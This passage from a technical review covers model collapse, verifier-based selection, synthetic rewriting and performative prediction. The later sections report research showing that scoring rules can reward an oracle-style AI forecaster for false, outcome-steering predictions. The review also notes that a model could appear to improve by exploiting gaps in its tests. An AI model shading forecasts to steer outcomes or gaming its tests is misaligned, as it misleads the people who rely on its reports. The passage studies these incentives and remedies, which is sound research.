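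Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models repeatedly trained on their pooled output degrade less than a single model trained on its own. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model. After each round, they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it equally again. A single model did best at first because it had the most data. Over ten rounds, four models had the lowest average perplexity, with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. The main runs used beam search, so shared random draws can't account for the difference.

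Having more models still helped when each round included 10% fresh human text, and it helped more with a larger base model. However, each of the 16 models trained on a sixteenth as much text per round as the single model, so some of their slower decline may have come from changing less rather than from correcting one another's errors.

### What models gain from each other's text

The copies in that experiment learned from random slices of the same data. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied models with different knowledge. Each model has a private human dataset, all the models share a public one, and in every generation they also train on a pool of text they produce together.

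Training on a common pool mainly makes the models more alike, as the two-word language shows. Suppose that "tea" makes up 60% of one model's human data and 80% of another's, and that each model trains on equal amounts of its own human text and the common pool. With unlimited samples, the pool averages 70%, so the models settle at 65% and 75%, which halves the gap between them. If people really write "tea" 70% of the time and both datasets were slightly wrong, sharing the pool has also halved each model's error. But if the datasets came from two regions with different habits, each model now describes its own region less accurately.

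For linear regression, Vu and colleagues prove that each model's expected weights become a mixture of the weights that each private dataset would give on its own. Under some conditions, a model can learn weights that another model's data determine but its own data do not. When the models train only on generated data, random error grows in proportion to the number of generations, as it does in a replacement loop with one model.

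They then fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one on science questions and the other on school maths problems. Both also trained on text from books. In each generation, the models wrote new text by completing prompts from their own private datasets. In the runs with model text, half or all of each model's training data came from the common pool. The table shows the loss on each subject before the loop and after 15 generations.

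| Training data | Science model on science | Science model on maths | Maths model on maths | Maths model on science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the loop | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Human text only | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Half model text | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Only model text | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

When half the training text was model-generated, each model improved on the other's subject and stayed almost as good at its own. When all of it was model-generated, the maths model's loss on maths rose from 1.2 to 1.9. The same pattern appeared with OPT-350m, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and groups of three models. The science model's lower loss on maths doesn't show that it could solve more maths problems, because it may have learned mainly how such solutions usually look.

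The models' answers also became more alike. Vu and colleagues converted the answers into vectors and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. When half the training text was model-generated, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science prompts and from 0.88 to 0.93 on maths prompts. With human text only, it fell to 0.70 and 0.79. On the book text that both models had trained on, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with model text and to 0.59 without it, so most of that increase doesn't depend on the exchange.

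### Convergence without retraining

Models can converge even if their parameters stay fixed. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three chat models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral read from a common store that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the store and wrote one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's future. One answer from each model then went into the store. By the end, about 90% of the store was model text.

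The models initially wrote about different things, including a stable price, adoption by large companies and new regulation. At step 60, all three sentences ended with "while facing market volatility and security concerns". The total measured distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5, and each model's own answers became less varied. Wang and colleagues used this set-up as a low-compute substitute for retraining, but it can't show what retraining would do to a model's parameters. The models may simply have summarised increasingly similar reading material, and the experiment covered only one question.

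Wang and colleagues also sketch a proof for a simpler system, in which each model is a mixture of fixed bell curves and only the proportions change. The expected gap between two models shrinks to about 37% of its size at every step, so it eventually vanishes. The proof assumes that the store starts with no human data, but in Vu and colleagues' set-up each model keeps training on its own human data, which can preserve some of the gap.

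*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) points out that every model contributes equally to the common text in both studies. The web may be far less balanced, and Vu and colleagues acknowledge that if one company dominated, the situation would again be that of a single model training on its own output. Five equal contributors with unrelated errors count as five models, but if one of them writes 80% of the text and the others write 5% each, they count as about 1.5.

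## Training on model text that has been checked, selected or rewritten

Pooling text from several models can average out errors that the models don't share, but it can't identify which statements are wrong. Developers rarely train on raw samples. They test generated programs by running them, check answers against a key, let people or other models choose between drafts, or have a model rewrite a human document. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used to produce some of the training data for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, in which automatic tests and model judges reject faulty records. Such steps can add information that raw samples lack, so results from repeated training on unselected model text don't apply directly.

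### What a verifier adds

Take a model that gives the right year for a village's first school in 60% of its answers. Its answers depend only on its parameters and on random numbers, and drawing more of them changes neither. A million answers would measure the model's 60% very precisely without revealing anything more about the school. The general rule is the data-processing inequality:

$$I(\text{world};\text{samples})\le I(\text{world};\text{model})\le I(\text{world};\text{training text})$$

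Here *I*(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits that someone learns about *A* by seeing *B*. Each step from text to model to samples can lose information about the world but can't add any.

A verifier is any test, person or model that decides which samples to keep. It can add information because its verdicts can depend on something other than the generator. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 600 of them right, and someone with access to the village archive keeps 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so the kept set is 87% right. On average, each verdict removes about 0.39 of the initial 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right. In mathematics, the question already implies the answer, so a verifier supplies calculation that the model failed to do rather than new facts.

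If φ is the share of right answers that the verifier keeps and ψ the share of wrong ones, selection changes the proportion of right answers from *a* to *a*′ as follows:

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'}=\frac{\varphi}{\psi}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

In the example, each round of selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5. If the next model reproduces the kept set exactly, it is right 87% of the time. Selecting from its answers produces a set that is 97% correct, and a third round raises this to 99.3%.

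This progress depends on the verifier's mistakes being independent from round to round. If the verifier always passes the same kinds of wrong answer, it will pass every error left after the first round, so a second round removes nothing and accuracy stays at 87%.

A verifier can also keep some wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose 2% of the original answers contain an especially convincing mistake, and the verifier keeps 95% of those answers, 90% of right answers and 20% of other wrong answers.

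| Rounds of selection | Right answers | Other errors | Convincing error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| 63 | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% |

Accuracy peaks after four rounds and then falls, but the share of answers that pass keeps rising, from 64% in the first round to about 92% in the 63rd. A developer who tracked only the pass rate would therefore miss the decline in accuracy.

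Selecting answers can also change the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. Of the answers kept, 87% are again right, but hard questions account for 33% of them, and for 27% after another round. A developer can prevent this by keeping the same number of answers for every question, if the model gets each question right at least occasionally.

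STaR, a self-training method from 2022, trains a model on its own worked solutions after checking that they reach the correct answer. This check still passes faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, so such reasoning can spread through training. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), successful projects of this kind combine checks with plenty of outside data and typically keep synthetic text below 20% of the training mixture.

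### How good the verifier must be

Selection can work only if the generator sometimes produces good answers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this with a transformer they trained on 200,000 examples to calculate matrix eigenvalues. When the model took the most likely token at each step, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. When it generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems. But choosing the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability produced an accurate answer only 19.2% of the time, so the model's own probabilities often failed to identify an accurate answer when there was one.

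Feng and colleagues also prove how bad a generator can be before selection fails. In their simplest case, each question has two possible answers, the training data are unlimited, and the verifier is equally reliable for both answers. A classifier trained on the kept answers succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

If a verifier keeps 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, right and wrong answers are equally common in the kept set when about 82% of the original answers are wrong. Without selection, this threshold is 50%. The classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers is below the threshold, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above.

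The jump occurs because this classifier always gives the majority answer. A language model that samples its answers would instead reproduce the proportions in its training set, so if 60% of the answers were right at the start, it would reach 87% rather than 100%. The theorem's minimum for a verifier is therefore realistic, but its predicted result is very optimistic.

The formula depends on how well the verifier separates this particular generator's good answers from its bad ones, which is different from the verifier's general ability. When Feng and colleagues trained models on news summaries written by Llama 2, the results were better when Llama 2 selected the summaries than when the stronger Llama 3 did. So a model can sometimes select usefully from its own output, even though the eigenvalue model could not.

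### Code models that check their own code

Programming should suit this approach, because a computer can run a program and test what it does. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned each of four open code models on its own programs over five rounds, selecting 5,000 programs for each round.

The study compared training on unfiltered programs with training on programs selected by two kinds of check. One outside check kept programs that compiled, and another kept programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. In the self-checks, the model generated 20,000 programs and kept either the quarter it could predict best or the quarter it rated highest. The table shows the share of single attempts that passed the tests in HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. For each kind of check, it gives the version with the best final score.

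| Model | Before the loop | No check | Outside check | Self-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every loop made the model worse. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs verification from outside the model, but these results don't show that outside verification is better, because a self-check gave the best final score for three of the four models. StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better on another benchmark (MBPP+) with no check than with the checks in the table.

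None of the outside checks tested whether a program solved its task. By the fifth round, 89.8% of Qwen's candidate programs compiled. If, for example, 10% of the candidates were correct, discarding those that didn't compile would raise that share to at most 11.1%. The study therefore shows that compiling is too weak a test, but it doesn't show what effect a good set of unit tests would have.

Song and colleagues also describe a "rubber-stamp" failure, in which the model's ratings of its own code rose while the code got worse. They prove that filtering has no effect if a model is equally likely to accept everything it tends to write. But their self-checks always kept the best-scoring quarter, so the filter would become useless only if the ranking stopped tracking quality, not just because all the ratings rose. In the fifth round, 32.0% of the Qwen programs kept by the self-check were valid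 when executed, compared with 33.4% with no check, so by this measure the ranking had stopped helping.

### Repeated selection as optimisation

People can select model outputs by taste as well as by correctness. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from both Midjourney's output and its users' preferences.

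Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop of this kind. A model generates several candidates, and a user chooses candidate *x* with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward *r*(*x*) measures how much the user likes it. The next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs. With many candidates and perfect training, the model's distribution after *t* rounds is

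$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

This matches a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best solution is proportional to $p_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so *t* rounds of selection have the same result as reinforcement learning with β = 1/*t*.

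The two methods also agree on a single training step. If *k*(*x*) is the probability that the verifier keeps *x*, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[k(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[k(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The left side is the direction that increases the pass rate fastest, which reinforcement learning follows. The right side is, up to a constant factor, the direction of the first cross-entropy training step on the model's own kept samples. Each round looks like ordinary copying, except that the source being copied changes from one round to the next.

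Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises in every round, by an amount at least proportional to the variance of $e^{r(x)}$. The loop therefore stops only when all the remaining outputs have equal reward. If some of the original outputs share the highest possible reward, the loop converges to only those outputs, in their original relative proportions. This narrowing happens even with unlimited samples and a sampling temperature of 1. Preference training can strengthen behavioural traits in the same way.

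Adding human text limits the narrowing but doesn't remove the verifier's influence. In the two-word language, where people write "tea" 70% of the time, suppose that selection doubles the odds of "tea" in the model's text. The frequency of "tea" then settles at 79% if half of every corpus is fresh human text, and at 94% if only a tenth is. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that human data keep the model within a limited distance of the human distribution but don't bring it back to that distribution.

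Adding human data may not protect a model if someone manipulates which outputs are selected for training. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that ordinary selection moved a model towards its users' favourite class, and that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against deliberately misleading selections.

### When preferences follow the model

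Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues analyse the case where tastes change along with the model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (October 2026). In each round, users choose among the model's outputs, the model learns from their choices, and the users' preferences then move part of the way towards what the new model typically produces.

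When readers' tastes shift towards the model's output, an early lead can matter more than what readers originally preferred. Suppose again that a model writes "tea" 70% of the time, but readers slightly prefer "coffee", so that selection initially raises the odds of "coffee" by about 10% per round. If their taste is fixed, "coffee" overtakes "tea" in the ninth round and eventually replaces it. If their taste moves a tenth of the way towards the model's output after each round, "tea" falls only to 66%. By then readers have seen so much "tea" that they prefer it, and "tea" eventually replaces "coffee".

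Wei and colleagues prove that, without human data, the system can settle on any one output that starts with a large enough advantage. With enough human data, it always settles in the same place wherever it starts. Their proof requires the share η of selected model output in the training data to satisfy

$$\eta\left[2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau})+4\tau e^{4\tau}\right]<1$$

where τ measures how strongly users favour the outputs they prefer. Even if users barely discriminate, the condition allows at most one sixth of the training data to be model output. At the value in the main experiments, τ = 5, it allows about one example in ten billion. Wei and colleagues say that the constants in the condition are worst-case values, and their experiments suggest that far less human data can be enough.

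In those experiments, an image model was retrained on selected pictures for 20 rounds. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in its output rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. In both cases, the output stayed close to an even mix when 90% of the training images were real and evenly divided among ten classes.

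The runs provide little evidence about changing tastes, however. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so the initial preference still had 82% of its original weight after 20 rounds. A fixed preference for aeroplanes would probably have given much the same result. In further tests, faster adaptation did not change the overall pattern. But all of these experiments simulated users with a formula, so there is still no direct evidence about how people's tastes change over repeated rounds.

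The choice of human data also mattered. When an even mix of real images made up half the training set, four classes that the researchers wanted to protect ended at between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output. All four stayed above 8% when the real images favoured those classes, even though real images then made up only a third of the training set.

### Rewriting human documents

When a model rewrites a human document, it can take facts from the document instead of from what it learned in training. A model that has never encountered the village school can turn a page about it into questions and answers, and the date will survive if the model copies it correctly. The data-processing inequality still applies, but the rewritten text can contain information from both the original page and the model. Producing each new version from the human original also prevents copying errors from accumulating across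 versions.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared rewriting human text with generating new text. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered English from Common Crawl. Mistral 7B either rewrote these pages, as clear encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from short prompts based on the crawl. The researchers measured the models' loss on separate collections of human text.

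When the training budget was large, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no faster than web text, and textbook text by itself was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbook text still beat web text after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%.

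Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, and an ordinary quality filter might achieve the same. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the study behind Hugging Face's "Synthetic Data Playbook", used stronger baselines. Its main experiments trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus, scored 13.77, and those trained on a high-quality part of FineWeb scored 11.82. The researchers then had Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rewrite documents from that part of FineWeb in four formats.

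| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problem with solution | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures beat both web corpora. Repeated runs varied by at most about half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Replacing half of the high-quality FineWeb text with rewritten low-quality pages also raised the score, from 11.82 to 12.99.

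Some of this gain may come from practice with the format of the tests. With a better generator, the table format raised scores on one question-answering benchmark by 18.72 points over DCLM, but all the rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on two tests of everyday reasoning. The best share of rewritten text therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do, which helps explain why the two studies disagree about it. Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied human prose and found the best share near 30%. Hugging Face's team measured benchmark scores, which improved at every share from 10% to 90% and peaked between 60% and 80%.

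Larger generators were not reliably better in either study. In Kang and colleagues' tests, text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was better than text from the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version brought no further improvement. In the Hugging Face tests with the maths format, text from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 led to a score of 15.31, and text from the 27-billion version to 14.76. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, likewise reports that a rewriting model's quality does not predict the quality of the data it produces, and that varied rewriting methods matter more as training grows to trillions of tokens.

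Variety may also explain why SmolLM2's rewrites trained better models than Qwen 3's, with an average score of 16.55 across the four formats against 14.49. In a sample of maths rewrites, Qwen 3 always included both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. A verifier that checked only for completeness would therefore have rated Qwen 3's less useful data higher. But Qwen 3's outputs were more repetitive. Of 10,000, 7,619 began with "Problem", whereas SmolLM2 had 1,897 different openings.

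### Whether successful synthetic data refute collapse

Such successes refute the strong claim that model text always harms training, whatever its kind and amount, though people often cite them as evidence for the broader claim that model collapse isn't a real danger. Dohmatob and colleagues had argued that even 1% of synthetic data could cause collapse, but Kang and colleagues found that loss fell when a third of the corpus was rewritten text.

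The calculations for replacement loops assume that each model trains on unselected samples from its predecessor, with no new information from outside. None of the successful methods meets that assumption. Checking answers adds information from the verifier, and rewritten documents carry information from their human-written sources. In Kang and colleagues' study, the small models may also have gained from what Mistral 7B had learned from its own training text. These results therefore don't contradict the calculations, which can't predict how a well-checked loop will behave.

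Kang and colleagues call their evidence on collapse "mixed" because the textbook data, which relied much more on the generator's own knowledge, often raised the loss. Neither they nor Hugging Face's team trained a second generation on text from their new models, so neither study shows what happens when the next generator learns from the previous one's rewrites.

Feng and colleagues go further, writing that "verification is all you need" to continue scaling up with synthesised data. Song and colleagues' experiment ran for several rounds and every version declined, but its checks were too weak to show whether verification is enough. A fairer test would run the same loop with thorough unit tests and measure the models on problems that those tests don't cover. If the developer used the same tests to select training data and measure progress, a model that had learned to exploit gaps in them would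 appear to be improving.

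## When a model's predictions change what it will be trained on

A unit test gives the same result for a program whichever model wrote it. People are less predictable because they act on predictions, and their actions become data for the next model. Drivers take another road when heavy traffic is forecast. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

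Perdomo and colleagues called such predictions performative. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on *D*(θ), the data that result from deploying it:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's loss on the example *z*. The parameters affect the risk twice, through the predictions and through the data.

### Stable and optimal predictions

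Suppose a website predicts which concerts will sell out. Fans who see a high probability buy early, so when the site predicts a probability *p*, a concert sells out with probability

$$f(p)=0.3+0.5p$$

A concert's chance of selling out stays at 30% if the site predicts 0 and rises to 80% if it predicts 1. If many concerts respond this way, the site can measure how often they sell out after each prediction.

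If the site starts by predicting 0.3, then 45% of the concerts sell out. It retrains on those results and predicts 0.45, and 52.5% sell out. After the next round it predicts 0.525. The gap between the prediction and 0.6 halves each round. If the site predicts 0.6, then 60% of the concerts sell out, and retraining doesn't change the prediction. A prediction that is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome is called a fixed point.

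Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces. They call it optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

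For the concerts, the stable prediction is 0.6, but it isn't optimal under either of two common losses.

| Prediction | True chance | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.971 bits |
| 0.82 | 71% | 0.218 | 0.921 bits |
| 1 | 80% | 0.200 | infinite |

The expected squared error is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so a prediction of 1 minimizes it, even though a fifth of the concerts then fail to sell out. Log loss, the measure used to train language models, is infinite when an event predicted with certainty doesn't happen. The prediction that minimizes expected log loss is about 0.82, which overstates the true chance by 11 percentage points.

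Log loss is the sum of entropy and divergence, so an inaccurate prediction can lower it by making the outcome more predictable. A prediction of 0.6 is accurate, so the divergence is zero and the loss is the entropy, 0.971 bits. A prediction of 0.82 raises the event's probability only to 71%, which adds 0.055 bits of divergence. But a 71% chance is less uncertain than a 60% chance, so the entropy falls to 0.866 bits and the total loss to 0.921 bits.

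Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the risk "learning" and "steering". Suppose the site raises its prediction from 0.6 to 1. If fans didn't react, its squared error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40, so the change is bad as learning. But the fans' reaction, which is the steering effect, then lowers the error by 0.20, leaving it 0.04 below where it started.

Someone who sees only the data from the stable model can't discover this. The site predicts 60%, and 60% of concerts sell out, so no other prediction fits those results better. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking stability requires data from only one model, whereas checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

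### When retraining converges

A fixed point exists whenever the true chance depends continuously on the prediction. On a graph of *f*, the curve starts at or above the diagonal line *f*(*p*) = *p* and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon made this argument about prices and elections in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount.

Retraining doesn't necessarily find that point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model if

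$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. This movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the concerts with squared error, ε is 0.5 and both β and γ are 2, so the distance halves each time.

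Perdomo and colleagues show that every condition matters by constructing, for each one, a loop that never settles when that condition fails. The simplest example is an event that happens if its predicted probability is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists. The theorem also has little bearing on large language models, because a neural network's loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere as its parameters change.

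Under similar conditions, if changing the data by one unit changes the loss by at most *L*, the stable and optimal models are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart. For the concerts with squared error, this bound is 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.4. Models within the bound can therefore still differ enough that one forecasts correctly and the other is badly wrong.

These results require the model's influence on the data to be weak. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies strong influence. He assumes that the average outcome is α*f*\*(*x*) + β*h*(*x*), where the first term doesn't depend on the model and *h*(*x*) is the deployed model's prediction. (His β is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness constant above.) In the concert example, the two terms are 0.3 and 0.5*p*, so the stable prediction is 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

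His example with stronger feedback is a video site whose predictions of watch time decide which videos it promotes. If an extra predicted minute adds more than a minute of actual viewing, plain retraining produces ever larger predictions. Hardt adds a penalty of strength δ for large predictions and proves that retraining converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ, to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*(x)$$

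The result is proportional to the part that the model doesn't influence, so it preserves the order of the videos but not their true watch times. Even the order can change if promotion helps some videos more than others.

Hardt also shows how to measure the influence before the predictions converge. The concert site's first three predictions were 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The second change (0.075) was half the first (0.15), so the feedback strength is 0.5, and the independent part is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. This works only if the response is linear and nothing else changes between rounds, conditions that a real platform would rarely meet exactly.

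### How influence breaks honest scoring

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the prediction and the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the highest expected score only by reporting the true probability. Log loss and squared error, with their signs reversed so that higher is better, are strictly proper.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every proper scoring rule can reward a false report when predictions affect the outcome. They were considering proposals for "oracle" AI, a system that only makes forecasts, but their results apply equally to human experts.

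For an event with two outcomes, a short derivation shows what goes wrong. If a forecaster reports *p* and the true chance is *q*, any smooth proper rule has the expected score

$$S(p,q)=G(p)+G'(p)(q-p)$$

where *G* is a convex function and *G*(*p*) is the expected score of a correct report. When the report changes the true chance to *f*(*p*), the score changes with the report at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}S(p,f(p))=G''(p)\,(f(p)-p)+G'(p)\,f'(p)$$

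The term with *f*(*p*) − *p* rewards accuracy and disappears at a fixed point. The term with *f*′(*p*) rewards influence and usually doesn't. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, the two must cancel, so its error is

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

An honest report between 0 and 1 can therefore be best only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or *G*′ is zero there. For log loss and squared error, *G*′ is zero only at a probability of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best report is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1 when the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions.

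The size of the error depends on how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. In the table, the honest report stays at 0.6 and only the strength of that influence changes.

| True chance after predicting *p* | Best report under log loss | Best report under squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (true chance 60%) | 0.6 (true chance 60%) |
| 0.45 + 0.25*p* | 0.65 (61%) | 0.65 (61%) |
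| 0.3 + 0.5*p* | 0.82 (71%) | 1 (80%) |

With log loss, the error given by the formula can't exceed about 0.224 times the slope of *f*. The concert example's error of 11 percentage points is close to the maximum for its slope of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points in their simulations with squared error.

Oesterheld and colleagues also found a way to nearly remove the error for events with two outcomes, using exponential functions to keep *G*′/*G*″ small everywhere. For example, if *G*(*p*) = *e*<sup>50*p*</sup>, the best concert prediction is 0.62 and the true chance is 61%. But a correct forecast of 0.6 then earns a reward almost 500 million times as large as a correct forecast of 0.2, so a forecaster rewarded this way would have little incentive to predict unlikely events accurately. They prove that no rule can make the error arbitrarily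 small when there are more than two outcomes, and a language model choosing its next word has tens of thousands.

### Ignoring the influence

Another approach leaves the scoring rule alone and changes what the forecaster optimises. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson, who also worked on the scoring-rule paper, analyse stop-gradients. A stop-gradient is an instruction in a training program to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust the model. If the program treats the true chance *f*(*p*) this way, the influence term disappears and leaves

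$$G''(p)\,(f(p)-p)$$

As long as *G* is curved, this is zero only at a fixed point. The concert site would raise a prediction below 0.6 and lower one above it.

A training program can produce the same effect without an explicit stop-gradient. It may record a prediction and its outcome, then calculate how a different prediction would have scored on the same outcome. The recorded outcome can't change, so the calculation gives no credit for influencing it. If the program instead tries many predictions and keeps those that score best after people have reacted, its predictions would move towards 0.82 or 1. These examples don't show which description fits the training of real models.

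Small updates of this kind can also reach fixed points that full retraining does not. Suppose that near the fixed point, each extra point of predicted traffic reduces the real traffic by 1.25 points. Full retraining then overshoots the fixed point by more each round. A model that moves its prediction only a fifth of the way towards the latest real traffic closes 45% of the remaining gap to the fixed point each round.

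A stop-gradient makes predictions accurate, but it doesn't select a good outcome when several accurate predictions are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect one, and the true chance is

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. The 60% prediction is unstable, because a small deviation from it grows with each round of retraining. A newspaper that starts by predicting 55% ends up predicting 10%, and one that starts at 65% ends up at 90%.

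The bank will probably survive in one case and probably fail in the other, yet the two final predictions are equally accurate, each with an expected log loss of 0.469 bits. No one could tell from the newspaper's error statistics that it had helped cause a bank run. Treutlein and Hudson think a forecaster with a stop-gradient is safer than one that picks among fixed points to improve its score, because the stop-gradient forecaster's final prediction depends on its starting point and method of search. They still consider it safest to ask only about things the forecaster can't influence.

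### Predicting what follows from each response

When a forecast affects the outcome through a response that people can observe, a forecaster can make a separate prediction for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic in which many people will be infected unless the government orders social distancing, which always prevents this. The government orders distancing whenever the predicted chance of many infections exceeds one half. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many, so no single probability is correct. But the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

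Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response named in the condition. Someone who knows which variables affect which, but not how, can be sure that a correct forecast exists only in this case.

Correct conditional forecasts can still score worse than false ones. For example, a firm might run whichever of two campaigns has the higher predicted chance of success, when the true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster leads the firm to choose the 50% campaign and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who gives that campaign a 20% chance and correctly gives the other 25% leads the firm to choose the other, and has an expected squared error of about 0.19. The firm never tests the false 20% forecast because it doesn't run that campaign.

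Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents such problems for every way forecasts might affect decisions. They offer two repairs. The first is to make the forecaster's reward the firm's own profit, so that the forecaster gains nothing by misleading the firm. The second is to add a bonus for accuracy to that reward, keeping the bonus smaller than the difference in expected profit between any two choices. The forecaster then does best by being honest about the chosen campaign, though the bonus can't guarantee honesty about the rejected one.

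The other repair is to penalise only the gap between prediction and reality, and not the unpredictability of the outcome. If *n* concerts receive the prediction *p* and a fraction $\hat p$ of them sell out, the penalty is

$$(\hat p-p)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

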